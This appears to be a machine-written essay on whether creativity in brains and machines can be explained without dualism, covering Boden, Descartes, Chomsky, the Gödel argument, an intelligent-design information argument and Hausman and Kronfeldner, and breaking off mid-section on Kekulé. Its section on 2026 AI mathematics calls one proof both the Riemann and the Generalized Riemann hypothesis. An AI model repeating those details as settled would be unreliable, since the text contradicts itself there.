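# Can Creativity in Brains and Machines Be Explained Without Dualism?

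## The question and its terms

Creativity is the ability to come up with new and valuable ideas or things, such as jokes, recipes, symphonies or scientific theories. An old tradition traces creative ideas to a source outside the physical world, such as a god or an immaterial soul. Most researchers who study creativity today look for the source in the brain, in the same processes of memory, attention and control that serve the rest of thought. The disagreement also matters for computer programs that compose music and paint pictures, because whether they do so creatively depends partly on what makes a human being creative.

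Paul McCartney's song "Yesterday", which the Beatles recorded in June 1965, is a useful case. McCartney woke one morning with the tune in his head and found chords for it on the piano beside his bed. Because he had dreamed the tune, he could not believe that he had written it. In recollections included in the song notes *"Yesterday" (Lennon, McCartney)*, he asked, "where did it come from?" His father knew a lot of old jazz tunes, and in a remark that Aaron Krerowicz quotes, McCartney wondered whether he had just remembered one of them. For about a month, according to Mental Floss, he asked people in the music business whether they had heard it before, and nobody claimed it. The words took longer, and he sang placeholder lyrics about scrambled eggs until he had them.

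McCartney's puzzle contains three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the process that produced the melody needed a nonphysical ingredient. The second is whether, if it didn't, calling the melody emergent explains anything. Emergent here means that the melody arose from many small events in the brain, none of which was a melody. The word covers both patterns that follow from low-level facts and laws, however long the derivation (weak emergence), and patterns that nobody could deduce from those facts even in principle (strong emergence). The third question is whether an account of how a brain arrived at "Yesterday" would also apply to a machine that arrived at an equally good tune. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, noted that many people would refuse to call a computer creative even if people valued its music as highly as "Yesterday".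 Their objection must therefore concern how the music came about or what sort of thing produced it.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is both new and valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), this formula is so widely accepted in the field that it is called "the standard definition". Benedek (2026), in *Creativity*, words it as "novel and effective", where "effective" means suited to the task or valued by people. He adds that judgements of both novelty and effectiveness vary with the time, the culture and the evaluator's background. Novelty alone seems not to be enough, since a random string of letters may be new but worthless. Kant made the same point when he observed that there can be "original nonsense".

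Many psychologists study creativity without stating a definition. Plucker, Beghetto and Dow sampled journal articles on creativity in 2004 and found an explicit definition in only 38%. A common method is to have experts rate what subjects produce, with painters judging paintings and published authors judging stories.

Philosophers dispute whether creative things must be valuable. A new method of torture can apparently be creative without being good. Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, and a cruel device may be good as a method of torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it fails as torture because it kills its victims before they suffer as much as its inventor wanted. Dustin Stokes objects instead that we learn nothing about creativity from being told that creative things are valuable, just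 as we learn nothing about how a carburettor works from being told that it is useful. His objection matters most here because value does not explain where a new idea came from, whether or not it belongs in the definition of creativity.

The word "creative" applies to processes, products and persons. In *Theories of Creativity*, the philosopher Julia Langkau describes a poet who has an idea, tries several ways of realising it and ends with a poem that readers recognise as new and valuable. We can call the poet, the process of writing or the poem creative. Most definitions start with the product, and count processes and persons as creative to the extent that they lead to creative products. But a creative person needs more than ability. We would not call someone creative if they could write good poems but never took any of their many chances to do so, which is why several philosophers describe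 a person's creativity as a disposition.

Philosophers generally agree that a creative product must also come about in the right way, but they disagree about what that way is. Proposed conditions include originality (partial independence from any model the creator could have copied), spontaneity (partial independence from prior knowledge, foresight and routine) and the involvement of an agent. If any such condition is correct, calling an object creative assumes something about its history. If you admire an arrangement of stones on a beach and then learn that wind and waves put them there, you may still find it beautiful, but you can no longer call it creative if creativity requires an agent.

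Langkau proposes dropping this link and using separate concepts for creative products and creative processes, partly because of how AI systems behave. These systems produce artworks and inventions that people cannot tell apart from human ones, but their processes lack features that seem necessary to creativity in humans. On her proposal, we can call these products creative and call the processes behind them creative only in a derived sense. The distinction is useful even if one doesn't accept that last step, because "This program is creative" may be a remark about the program's output, which anyone can check by looking, or about its workings, which nobody can judge from the output alone.

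### New to whom, and new in what way

An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in all of history. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is *psychologically* creative because it is surprising, valuable and new to her, even though Shakespeare used the image before she did. Shakespeare's was also *historically* creative because, as far as anyone knows, nobody had thought of it before him. Historical creativity is a special case of psychological creativity, since whatever is new in all of history is also new to its creator.

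Boden thinks psychological creativity is the kind that a theory of the mind must explain. Such a theory has to show how a person came to think of something she had never thought before. Whether somebody else had the idea centuries earlier makes no difference to what went on in her head.

For a month McCartney asked people whether they recognised the tune, and their answers were relevant to both kinds of creativity. If someone had recognised it, McCartney might have heard it once and forgotten, in which case it was not new even to him. Or he might have independently come up with a tune another composer had already written, as Newton and Leibniz each developed the calculus, and his work would still have been psychologically creative. Nobody recognised it, which is fair evidence, though not proof, that the tune was new in both senses.

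Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they are new. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. Combining ideas at random is rarely enough, because people value a combination only if they can find an intelligible connection between its parts.

Boden's other two kinds of creativity depend on what she calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought with basic elements and rules for combining them. Chess, the sonnet and tonal harmony are examples. *Exploratory* creativity finds something that the rules already allowed but nobody had noticed. When Dickens called Scrooge a "squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", he kept to English grammar, which permits any number of adjectives before a noun, though few writers would think of using seven. *Transformational* creativity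 changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in its home key, which allowed atonal works that the older style excluded. Boden describes such ideas as impossible before the change, by which she means that they broke the rules of the style, not a law of nature.

By this scheme, the melody of "Yesterday" looks exploratory because it stays well within the harmony of popular song. The string arrangement is closer to combination. The Beatles' producer, George Martin, spread McCartney's chords across a quartet in the manner of Bach, and McCartney then asked for a bluesy seventh in the cello part, which Martin joked Bach would not have written.

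Boden means her three kinds of creativity to mark different psychological processes, each with its own sort of surprise. Langkau doubts that surprise is a reliable guide, because what surprises us depends on what we have met before and still remember. She also raises the possibility that all three kinds come down to a single process, such as combining ideas in new ways. The doubt seems fair. A musician can see from a score which rules of a style the composer kept or broke, but not what happened in the composer's head. Boden's kinds are safest as descriptions of how a new idea relates to the style it came from, and finding the mechanism behind the idea takes other evidence.

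### Physicalism and the two dualisms

*Physicalism* is the view that everything that exists, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by what is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates the second possibility with the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. No single physical object seems to be identical with the court, yet a physicalist can hold that physical facts about people, buildings and documents settle every fact about it. Similarly, a physicalist thinks the physical facts about McCartney and his surroundings that morning settled every fact about his mind, including which tune was in it and how it sounded to him.

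Philosophers usually make "fixed by" precise with the concept of *supervenience*. One level supervenes on another when nothing can differ at the first without some difference at the second. David Lewis's example was a dot-matrix picture. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and blank places, so two pictures could not differ in their symmetry without differing somewhere in a dot. If physicalism is true, minds supervene on physical facts as the symmetry supervenes on the dots. Any possible world physically identical to ours would then be identical in all other respects too, and so would contain a McCartney with "Yesterday" in his head.

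Most philosophers now think supervenience is too weak to define physicalism by itself. Kit Fine's standard example is the set whose only member is Socrates. The set exists whenever Socrates does, so facts about it supervene on facts about him, but a set is a very different thing from a man. A dualist could likewise hold that the mind accompanies the brain with strict necessity but has a different nature, and supervenience would not rule this out.

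*Substance dualism* is the view that the mind is a non-physical thing distinct from the body. Descartes, its best-known proponent, held that the mind's nature is to think, that the body is extended in space, and that the mind could exist without the body. A substance dualist might suppose that the melody took shape in McCartney's soul, which then moved his fingers to the right keys.

*Property dualism* holds that there is only physical stuff, but that some of it has mental properties that physics does not account for. The usual candidate is conscious experience. If the property dualist is right, a scientist could record every event in McCartney's auditory system and still leave out what it was like for him to hear the tune.

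Rejecting the soul therefore does not rule out dualism, because a person can be a material object with no non-physical parts and still have a non-physical "aspect", as the encyclopedia entry *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind* puts it. A sizeable minority of philosophers favour dualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) cites a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 51% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards materialism (another name for physicalism) about consciousness, 22% towards dualism and 8% towards panpsychism, roughly the view that the things physics describes are themselves partly or wholly mental. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore overstates the agreement among philosophers when it describes physicalism as close to universal in cognitive science and philosophy.

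The main argument for physicalism is that every physical event that has a cause appears to have a physical one. McCartney's walk to the piano was a physical event, and his wish to keep hold of the tune was among its causes, so the natural conclusion is that the wish was physical too. Some dualists reply that nonphysical things can affect the physical world. Others accept that they can't, and conclude that the brain produces experience but experience has no effects, a view known as epiphenomenalism.

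An epiphenomenalist can agree with a physicalist that physical events produced the melody of "Yesterday" and led McCartney to the piano. The epiphenomenalist adds that the felt sound of the tune was a non-physical effect of those events and played no part in causing them. So an argument that consciousness is not physical does not, on its own, show that composing needs a non-physical ingredient. That conclusion requires a further premise, either that experience helps cause creative work or that nothing counts as creative without experience.

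### Functional organisation

The question about machines also depends on the idea of *functional organisation*, the pattern of causal roles among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. One thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and another has an electronic sensor. If one part of each responds to the temperature and makes another part switch the heating on or off, the two thermostats share a functional organisation at that level of description. Many ordinary kinds of thing also have no fixed composition, and we identify them mostly by what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives hurricanes and currency devaluations as examples.

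Many philosophers think the same holds for mental states, so that creatures with quite different biology might share a belief or a pain, and perhaps an AI system with no biology might too. This possibility is called multiple realisability. Physicalism allows it but doesn't require it. A physicalist who identifies each kind of mental state with a particular kind of state in nerve tissue could accept a complete physical explanation of "Yesterday" and still deny that any of it applies to silicon.

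A physicalist who thinks functional organisation is what matters cannot dismiss the machine for what it is made of. But they still have to work out how the machine is organised and at what level of detail to compare it with a brain, since two systems may produce equally good tunes and have very little in common inside.

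## Arguments that no mechanism could be creative

Some thinkers argue that no machine could be creative, however its parts were arranged. By a machine, or *mechanism*, they mean a system whose behaviour follows from its parts and their arrangement. If physicalism is true, a brain probably fits that description. People are creative, so if these thinkers are right, people are not machines. Their arguments differ mainly over which human ability they think a mechanism cannot have.

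### Possession in Plato's *Ion*

The oldest of these arguments is about poets. Ion makes his living by reciting Homer, and he can talk about Homer at length but has little to say about any other poet. Socrates puts this down to divine inspiration and then explains the poets in the same way. Plato, in *Ion*, has him call the poet "a light and winged and holy thing" who can invent nothing until he is out of his senses. The reasoning is roughly this:

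1. If poets composed by skill, a poet who had mastered one kind of verse could compose every kind.
2. In fact, a poet who is good at one kind of verse is not good at any other.
3. So poets do not compose by skill.
4. If they do not compose by skill, a god composes through them.

A skilled poet probably could not compose every kind of verse, since skills are often narrow. A fine violinist may be unable to play the trumpet. Some poets also write more than one kind of verse. Shakespeare wrote sonnets, comedies and tragedies, and Plato's own *Symposium* ends with Socrates arguing that the same man could write both comedy and tragedy.

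The last step leaves out the possibility that a poem comes from the poet's own mind by a process the poet can neither observe nor reduce to rules. McCartney's dreamed tune felt to him like someone else's, but he had been listening to songs and writing them for years. An appeal to a god also leaves creativity unexplained, because a god who dictates a poem must have thought of it first. Aristotle preferred a more ordinary account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he treated poetry as a rational activity in which the poet uses characters and plot turns to produce certain emotions in an audience.

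### Descartes's two tests

In *Discours de la méthode* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that looked and moved like a human being. He thought two signs would always reveal that it was a machine. First, it could not arrange its words in different ways to answer the sense of whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can, though it might utter words and even cry out that we were hurting it if we touched it in the right place. Second, it would fail at some things, even if it did others as well as we do or better, and those failures would show that it acted from the disposition of its organs and not from knowledge.

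The same consideration lies behind both tests. Descartes called reason "a universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular disposition for each particular action. He concluded that it was "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for one machine to contain enough of these dispositions to act in all the circumstances of life as reason makes us act. We can set the argument out like this:

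1. Human beings can reply sensibly to anything anyone says to them and act sensibly in any situation.
2. A machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each particular action.
3. No machine could contain enough arrangements to cover every remark and every situation.
4. So no machine could speak and act as human beings do.
5. So human beings have something that does not come from matter, namely a rational soul.

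The claim about human beings is roughly true, though people often misunderstand each other and sometimes have no idea what to do. Descartes was also right that nobody could build a machine with a separate arrangement for every occasion. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for a designer to store a reply to each.

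Descartes was wrong to claim that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. A small circuit can add two binary digits and pass on a carry, and a row of 64 such circuits can add any two 64-digit binary numbers. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of such numbers, and the row has no separate part for any of them. Alan Turing generalised the point in 1936 when he described a single machine that could carry out any computation, given suitable instructions on a tape. Its working parts stay the same, and only the instructions change. So a machine can be a universal instrument too, at least for computation, though Descartes had no way of knowing this in 1637.

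Today's machines still do badly at some things that most people find easy, including a good deal of housework, so no existing machine passes the second test completely. A follower of Descartes might point this out, but Descartes needed the stronger claim that no machine ever could pass, and his only reason for it was that machines need a separate arrangement for each action.

### Chomsky on ordinary speech

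The linguist Noam Chomsky revived Descartes's first test in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), where he wrote of "the creative aspect of language use". He meant something everyone does in everyday talk. Our speech is *unbounded*, because we constantly produce and understand sentences we have never met. It is *free of stimulus control*, because neither our surroundings nor our bodily state fixes what we say. And it is *appropriate*, because what we say usually suits the situation and makes sense to others, who may realise they could have said something similar themselves.

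Chomsky had illustrated freedom from stimulus control in 1959, in his review of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. Skinner wanted to explain speech as responses to stimuli. For example, a person looking at a certain painting might say "Dutch". Chomsky replied that the person might just as well say that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or might mention last summer's camping trip. We can tell which feature of the scene was the "stimulus" only after hearing the remark.

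Grammar accounts for the first of the three features. If one rule allows a sentence to contain another sentence, as in "Mary thinks that John said that it was raining", then a finite set of rules yields unlimited sentences. But grammar doesn't account for a speaker's choice of one sentence over all the others. An opponent of mechanism could take up the argument at this point:

1. Neither a speaker's surroundings nor her internal state determines what she says, yet what she says is appropriate.
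2. Whatever a mechanism does is either determined by its input and internal state or random.
3. Determined speech would not be free in this sense, and random speech would not be appropriate.
4. So no mechanism could speak as people do.

The evidence for the first premise is weaker than it looks. The painting example shows that the scene alone doesn't determine the remark, but the scene together with the speaker's memories, mood and plans might. Nobody has ever put the same speaker in exactly the same state twice to find out.

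The third premise also has a gap, because a mechanism can combine determination with chance. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Unsuitable words are kept unlikely, and the random draw means the same question can get different answers. People probably do not choose their words this way, but the example shows that speech can be partly random and still appropriate.

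Chomsky does not conclude that we have souls. He thinks Descartes was reasonable to propose a second substance, given the physics of the time. Descartes thought bodies acted on one another only by contact, and human speech did not seem to work that way. Then Newton proposed that bodies attract each other across empty space, and physicists gave up the idea that all physical action is by contact. In Chomsky's view, nobody since then has had a fixed notion of body to contrast with mind, and "physical" has come to mean roughly whatever our best science includes. If present science can't explain how we choose our words, later science may add something that can. He also takes seriously the possibility that we will never find an explanation, because human minds are limited and some questions may be beyond us, as prime numbers are beyond a rat. In that case, our failure to explain how we choose our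 words would reflect our limits and would not be evidence for a soul.

### The Gödel argument

The arguments so far are about what people say and do. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued instead from a theorem of logic. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The theorem is about *formal systems*. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference so precise that a computer could check any proof. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G for which F proves

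G ↔ "F does not prove G".

Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. But G is equivalent to the statement that F has no proof of G, so F would also prove the negation of G and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and so G is true.

A computer that lists mathematical statements one after another corresponds to a formal system that has those statements among its theorems. This lets Lucas apply the result to minds:

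1. Suppose that a machine could do all the mathematics that a certain mathematician can do. Then some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that she can establish.
2. F is consistent.
3. If F is consistent, F does not prove its own Gödel statement G.
4. By following Gödel's reasoning, the mathematician can establish that G is true.
5. So she can establish a statement that F does not prove, which contradicts the supposition.

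The third premise is Gödel's theorem and is beyond dispute. Most critics attack the fourth. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if F covers everything she can establish in arithmetic, she cannot prove its consistency either.

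Perhaps we can simply see that a short list of familiar axioms, such as the usual ones for arithmetic, is consistent. But a system that could prove everything a human brain can would presumably be enormous, and we could not tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that we might not be able to tell that the system was ours, so a person could be a machine and never find out which one.

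We also have reason to doubt that mathematicians are always consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. In June 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him, showing that these laws led to a contradiction. Lucas answered such cases by saying that people withdraw their mistakes when they find them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. But a programmer can also write a program that withdraws statements when it finds a contradiction. The statements such a program accepts at a given moment need not be the theorems of any consistent system, so Gödel's theorem does not limit the program in the way Lucas's argument requires.

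Penrose offered a second version of the argument to avoid some of these difficulties. Suppose I come to believe that I am F. I am sure that my mathematical methods are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths, so I can infer that F is sound. I can then infer that F remains sound when I add to it the assumption that I am F. This enlarged system is supposed to cover everything I can infer from that assumption, but it cannot prove its own Gödel statement, which I can now see is true. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that I am not F. David Chalmers replied in 1995 by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that we know our own methods are sound, without supposing that we are machines. If Chalmers is right, we have to give up our certainty that our methods are sound, which Penrose's argument needs as much as Lucas's did.

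Gödel was more cautious than either of them. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve. His theorems don't establish which is true. He hoped the first was true but did not claim to have proved it.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not establish dualism. Penrose believes that mathematical understanding comes from the brain and that the brain is physical. He concludes that some physical process in the brain must be *non-computable*, meaning that no computer program could fully simulate it. He proposes that this process follows a still unknown law governing how quantum states collapse, which he connects with gravity. In *Shadows of the Mind* he distinguishes his position from the view that science cannot explain the mind in physical terms, which he rejects. His proposal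 about the brain is physicalist, though few physicists or neuroscientists accept it.

The argument also has less to do with creativity than it seems. A computer can write down the Gödel statement for a given system by following a routine procedure. Lucas and Penrose think a machine lacks the insight that the statement is true, but a mathematician who has learned the theorem gets that insight by applying the same recipe every time. Finding the theorem was creative, but the argument gives no reason to think that a machine could not have found it.

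### The argument from information

A recent argument starts from probability. Holloway and Marks, in *Programmers*, an excerpt from a 2023 book from the Discovery Institute's press, ask whether a brain that arose by evolution could produce the amount of meaningful prose that people write. The Discovery Institute is the best-known organisation promoting intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are the work of a designer. The argument has these steps:

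1. If naturalism is true, the human brain is a product of evolutionary chance.
2. A brain of that origin could produce meaningful text only if random generation could find it.
3. Random generation could not find a meaningful text of a few hundred letters, even with all the resources of the universe.
4. Information is conserved, so a process cannot end up with more of it than went in.
5. So the brain could not be creative unless an external source had crafted it.

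The claim about random generation is correct. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³⁰⁰, or about 10⁴²⁹, strings of 300 characters. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per letter, which suggests that roughly 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, of those strings are plausible English. A random string would therefore be English about once in 10³³⁹ tries. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. Even if every operation had been a try, success would be virtually impossible. Holloway and Marks reach the same conclusion with a much looser standard, counting any sequence of dictionary words as a success.

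But nobody writes by drawing letters at random. A person who writes a sentence already knows words, grammar and something about the subject, and this knowledge rules out nearly all of the 10⁴²⁹ strings before she begins. Evolution only had to produce a brain that could learn a language, not the sentence itself, and it did so by keeping small improvements over a very long time. Mutation is random in the sense that it occurs regardless of what an animal needs, but natural selection is not random, because some variants reliably leave more offspring than others.

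In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins showed how much it helps to keep partial successes, using a program that searched for the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". There are about 10⁴⁰ strings of that length, far too many for blind guessing to find the right one. The program copied a random string with occasional errors, kept the copy nearest to the target and repeated the process. In the run he described first, it reached the line in 43 generations.

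Defenders of the information argument object that Dawkins put the answer into the program by giving it the target. They appeal to conservation of information, the claim that any search that does better than chance must have had information about its target to begin with. They are partly right, because a search method that works well on one kind of problem does worse than guessing on others, and no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But living things face only the problems of a world with regularities, where similar plants tend to be similarly nourishing and a slightly better eye is usually of some use. Natural selection can draw information from that world, and so can a child who learns to speak by listening to her parents. The information that goes into a sentence therefore does have external sources, but these include the speaker's ancestors, teachers and surroundings,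 and the argument does not show that there must also be a designer.

Even if every premise were true, the argument would not support dualism, because its conclusion is about the origin of the brain. A designer might have made a wholly physical brain that thinks up poems by wholly physical processes.

### What machines produced in 2026

All of these authors except Holloway and Marks wrote before machines could do much that looked creative. By the end of 2026, AI systems had produced new mathematics that experts had sought for decades. Mathematics is a good test because others can check whether a proof is correct.

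On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a large set of mathematical papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an "internal frontier model", which the company had not released. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

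A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its model's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Such disputes matter to creativity as well as credit, because a copied proof could be correct but would not be original.

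*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, is about the classic problem of finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It acknowledges OpenAI's models for help with some of the proofs and the writing, which makes it a weaker example of machine creativity than the October results.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the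 Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code compiles, its final theorem is exactly the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

This proof was much more of a joint effort than the October results. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising simple case and Claude then went far beyond him. Nobody yet has a full explanation of the proof that a person could read from start to finish. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it still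 relies on thirteen assumptions that it takes from the Lean code without proving them. Mathematicians nevertheless value the result. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

These results count most heavily against Descartes. OpenAI gave its 4,000 problems to one model, mostly in a single prompt each, without building a separate arrangement of parts for each problem. The model replied to hundreds of them with new and relevant mathematics. Descartes said that even the dullest person can answer everyday remarks, but very few people could answer these problems. He thought that a machine's answers would themselves reveal that it was a machine, and on these problems they did not. This counts against him even if, as John Searle argued with his Chinese room thought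 experiment, a machine can give the right answers without understanding them.

The results also make it very hard to maintain that a physical process can reach meaningful text only by random sampling. A proof is far harder to produce by chance than a string of dictionary words, and these systems found proofs many pages long. Holloway and Marks could reply that people designed the systems and trained them on human writing, so an external source supplied the information. That would be a fair reply, but in making it they would concede that a physical system can write meaningful text once it has the right information. The dispute would then be about where brains got their information.

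The October results are less relevant to Chomsky's description of speech. People chose the problems and the model responded to prompts, so we can learn little from the results about whether a machine could speak without anything in particular prompting it. They also don't settle Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine only carries out what we order it to do, because whether she is right depends on where the ideas came from.

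Listing theorems that machines have proved does not weaken the Gödel argument, however long the list. Lucas and Penrose can accept that a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis, or any other particular theorem. They claim that for every consistent machine there is at least one truth, its Gödel statement, that the machine cannot prove and we can recognise. The reply has to come from logic. We can recognise that this statement is true only if we know that the machine is consistent.

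The check on the Riemann proof illustrates this reply. Two of the programs that accepted the proof have themselves been proved never to accept a false one. But the Lean and Mathlib communities describe those guarantees as "relative to set theory", meaning that they hold only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. Mathematicians trust these axioms because they seem natural and because a century of work has turned up no contradiction. They have no proof of consistency that does not assume at least as much, so here the human experts rely on the same unproved assumption as the programs.

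The 2026 results do weaken a broader idea that makes the Gödel argument attractive, which is that finding deep new mathematics takes insight that no computation could supply. The language models behind these proofs run on ordinary computers, and everything they do is computable apart from any random draws. Even if human mathematicians have a non-computable faculty, a system without it can find proofs that they had failed to find for decades.

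## How new ideas can have causes

Someone who grants that a physical system can write a good tune or prove a hard theorem may still doubt that it has produced anything new. If the state of the world on the evening before McCartney's dream, together with the laws of nature, fixed which melody he would wake up with, then the dream seems to have produced nothing new. *Determinism* is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix every later event in this way.

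Boden describes a more general form of the worry in *The Creative Mind*. Either what came before a new idea was similar to it, so the idea is not really new, or it was different, and we cannot see how the idea came from it. Anyone who tries to explain creativity then seems to end up denying that it happens or appealing to magic.

### Hausman on genuine novelty

The philosopher Carl Hausman concluded that creativity has no causal explanation. As Hausman (1985), in *Discourse on Novelty and Creation*, saw it, genuine novelty is "unaccounted for by antecedents", and to explain everything by causes is a way of "denying that there is anything new under the sun". His argument comes to this:

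1. A creative idea is genuinely new.
2. Nobody could predict or explain a genuinely new thing from earlier events, even in principle.
3. If earlier events and the laws of nature fix an idea, then a being who knew all of them could predict and explain it.
4. So earlier events and the laws of nature do not fix any creative idea.

A determinist can agree that nobody in 1964 could have predicted "Yesterday". Hausman needs the stronger claim that the song was unpredictable in principle, meaning that even a being with complete knowledge and unlimited powers of calculation could not have predicted it. Philosophers call this imaginary being Laplace's demon, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who described it in 1814.

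The second premise is the doubtful one. If the demon could have derived the melody from the state of the world in 1900, then that state implied that the melody would exist one day. It doesn't follow that the melody already existed. Stokes and Paul point out in *Naturalistic Approaches to Creativity* that something new is added to the world when a prediction comes true. A chemist may know exactly which compound will form when she mixes two substances, even if that compound has never existed before.

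McCartney's tune would be creative even if the demon had to work it out to predict it, and so had it before he did. McCartney would not have got it from the demon. Leibniz's calculus was likewise creative, although Newton had one too.

Evolution shows that new kinds of thing can have causes, though not that evolution itself is creative. In a passage of *Cumulative Record* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, Skinner wrote that "novelty or originality can occur in a wholly deterministic system". He pointed to the variety of living things, which is far greater than that of works of art. Feathers were new when they first evolved, whether or not every mutation behind them had a cause.

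### Independence from particular causes

Maria Kronfeldner gives the fullest reply to Hausman in *Creativity naturalized* (2009) and returns to it in *Explaining creativity* (2017). She notes in the later work that a view like Hausman's leads to a paradox. If an act is truly creative, we cannot explain it, and if we do explain it, it was not truly creative. On this view, if neuroscientists traced every step by which a brain arrived at a great melody, they would show that the melody was not creative.

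In her diagnosis, the paradox comes from a definition. The view equates creativity with *metaphysical freedom*, which is freedom from causal determination, and the equation runs into a dilemma:

- Suppose that people are part of nature and that science could in principle explain whatever they do. Then nobody has metaphysical freedom, so nobody is creative. But some people clearly are.
- Suppose instead that people do have metaphysical freedom. Philosophers who believe in it usually think that all human beings have it, and to the same degree. Then everybody is creative, and equally so. But some people are more creative than others, and a person who votes for a political party is not being creative, however free the vote.

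Hausman could escape the dilemma by saying that metaphysical freedom is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. The voter would then have this freedom but lack something else creativity requires, such as talent. The first half of the dilemma also wouldn't be a problem for someone who already thinks that science cannot explain human action. So the dilemma works against equating creativity with freedom, but Kronfeldner still has to show that creativity doesn't require freedom.

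Kronfeldner asks what we contrast creativity with. A potter who makes a pot the way her teacher showed her has made a new object, but she has copied a model. Another potter invents his own technique and uses it to make pot after pot. He copies nobody, but by the hundredth pot he is following a routine. These contrasts lead Kronfeldner to two conditions of partial independence, originality and spontaneity. The first potter lacks originality because she depends on a model, and the second comes to lack spontaneity because he depends on a method he already knows and can foresee the result.

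Each condition limits the influence of one sort of cause. An idea can meet both conditions in a deterministic world, where its causes fully determine it. The independence need only be partial, because creative people learn a great deal from others. McCartney, for example, used chords that thousands of songwriters had used before him. Independence comes in degrees, so creativity does too, which fits how we ordinarily think about people better than all-or-nothing freedom does.

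A person can also have a spontaneous idea while pursuing a goal. In the legend, Archimedes had been wondering how to tell whether a crown was pure gold when he saw the water rise in his bath. He was looking for an answer, but he could not produce one at will in the way that he could raise his arm.

An opponent might object that Kronfeldner defined creativity to suit determinists. We can test her definition by asking what we would have to learn about "Yesterday" to stop calling it creative. If McCartney's father had often played the tune at home, we would say that McCartney had remembered it. If McCartney had followed a chart that turns any date into a melody, we would give most of the credit to the chart's designer. But if we learned only that his brain cells had obeyed the laws of chemistry all night, we would probably still call the song creative. These reactions fit Kronfeldner's conditions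 much better than Hausman's.

### Kekulé's dream

Kronfeldner's main example is August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists were used to picturing carbon compounds as open chains. Many years later, Kekulé said that the idea came to him as he dozed by the fire. He saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes, and then saw that "one of the snakes had seized hold of its own tail".

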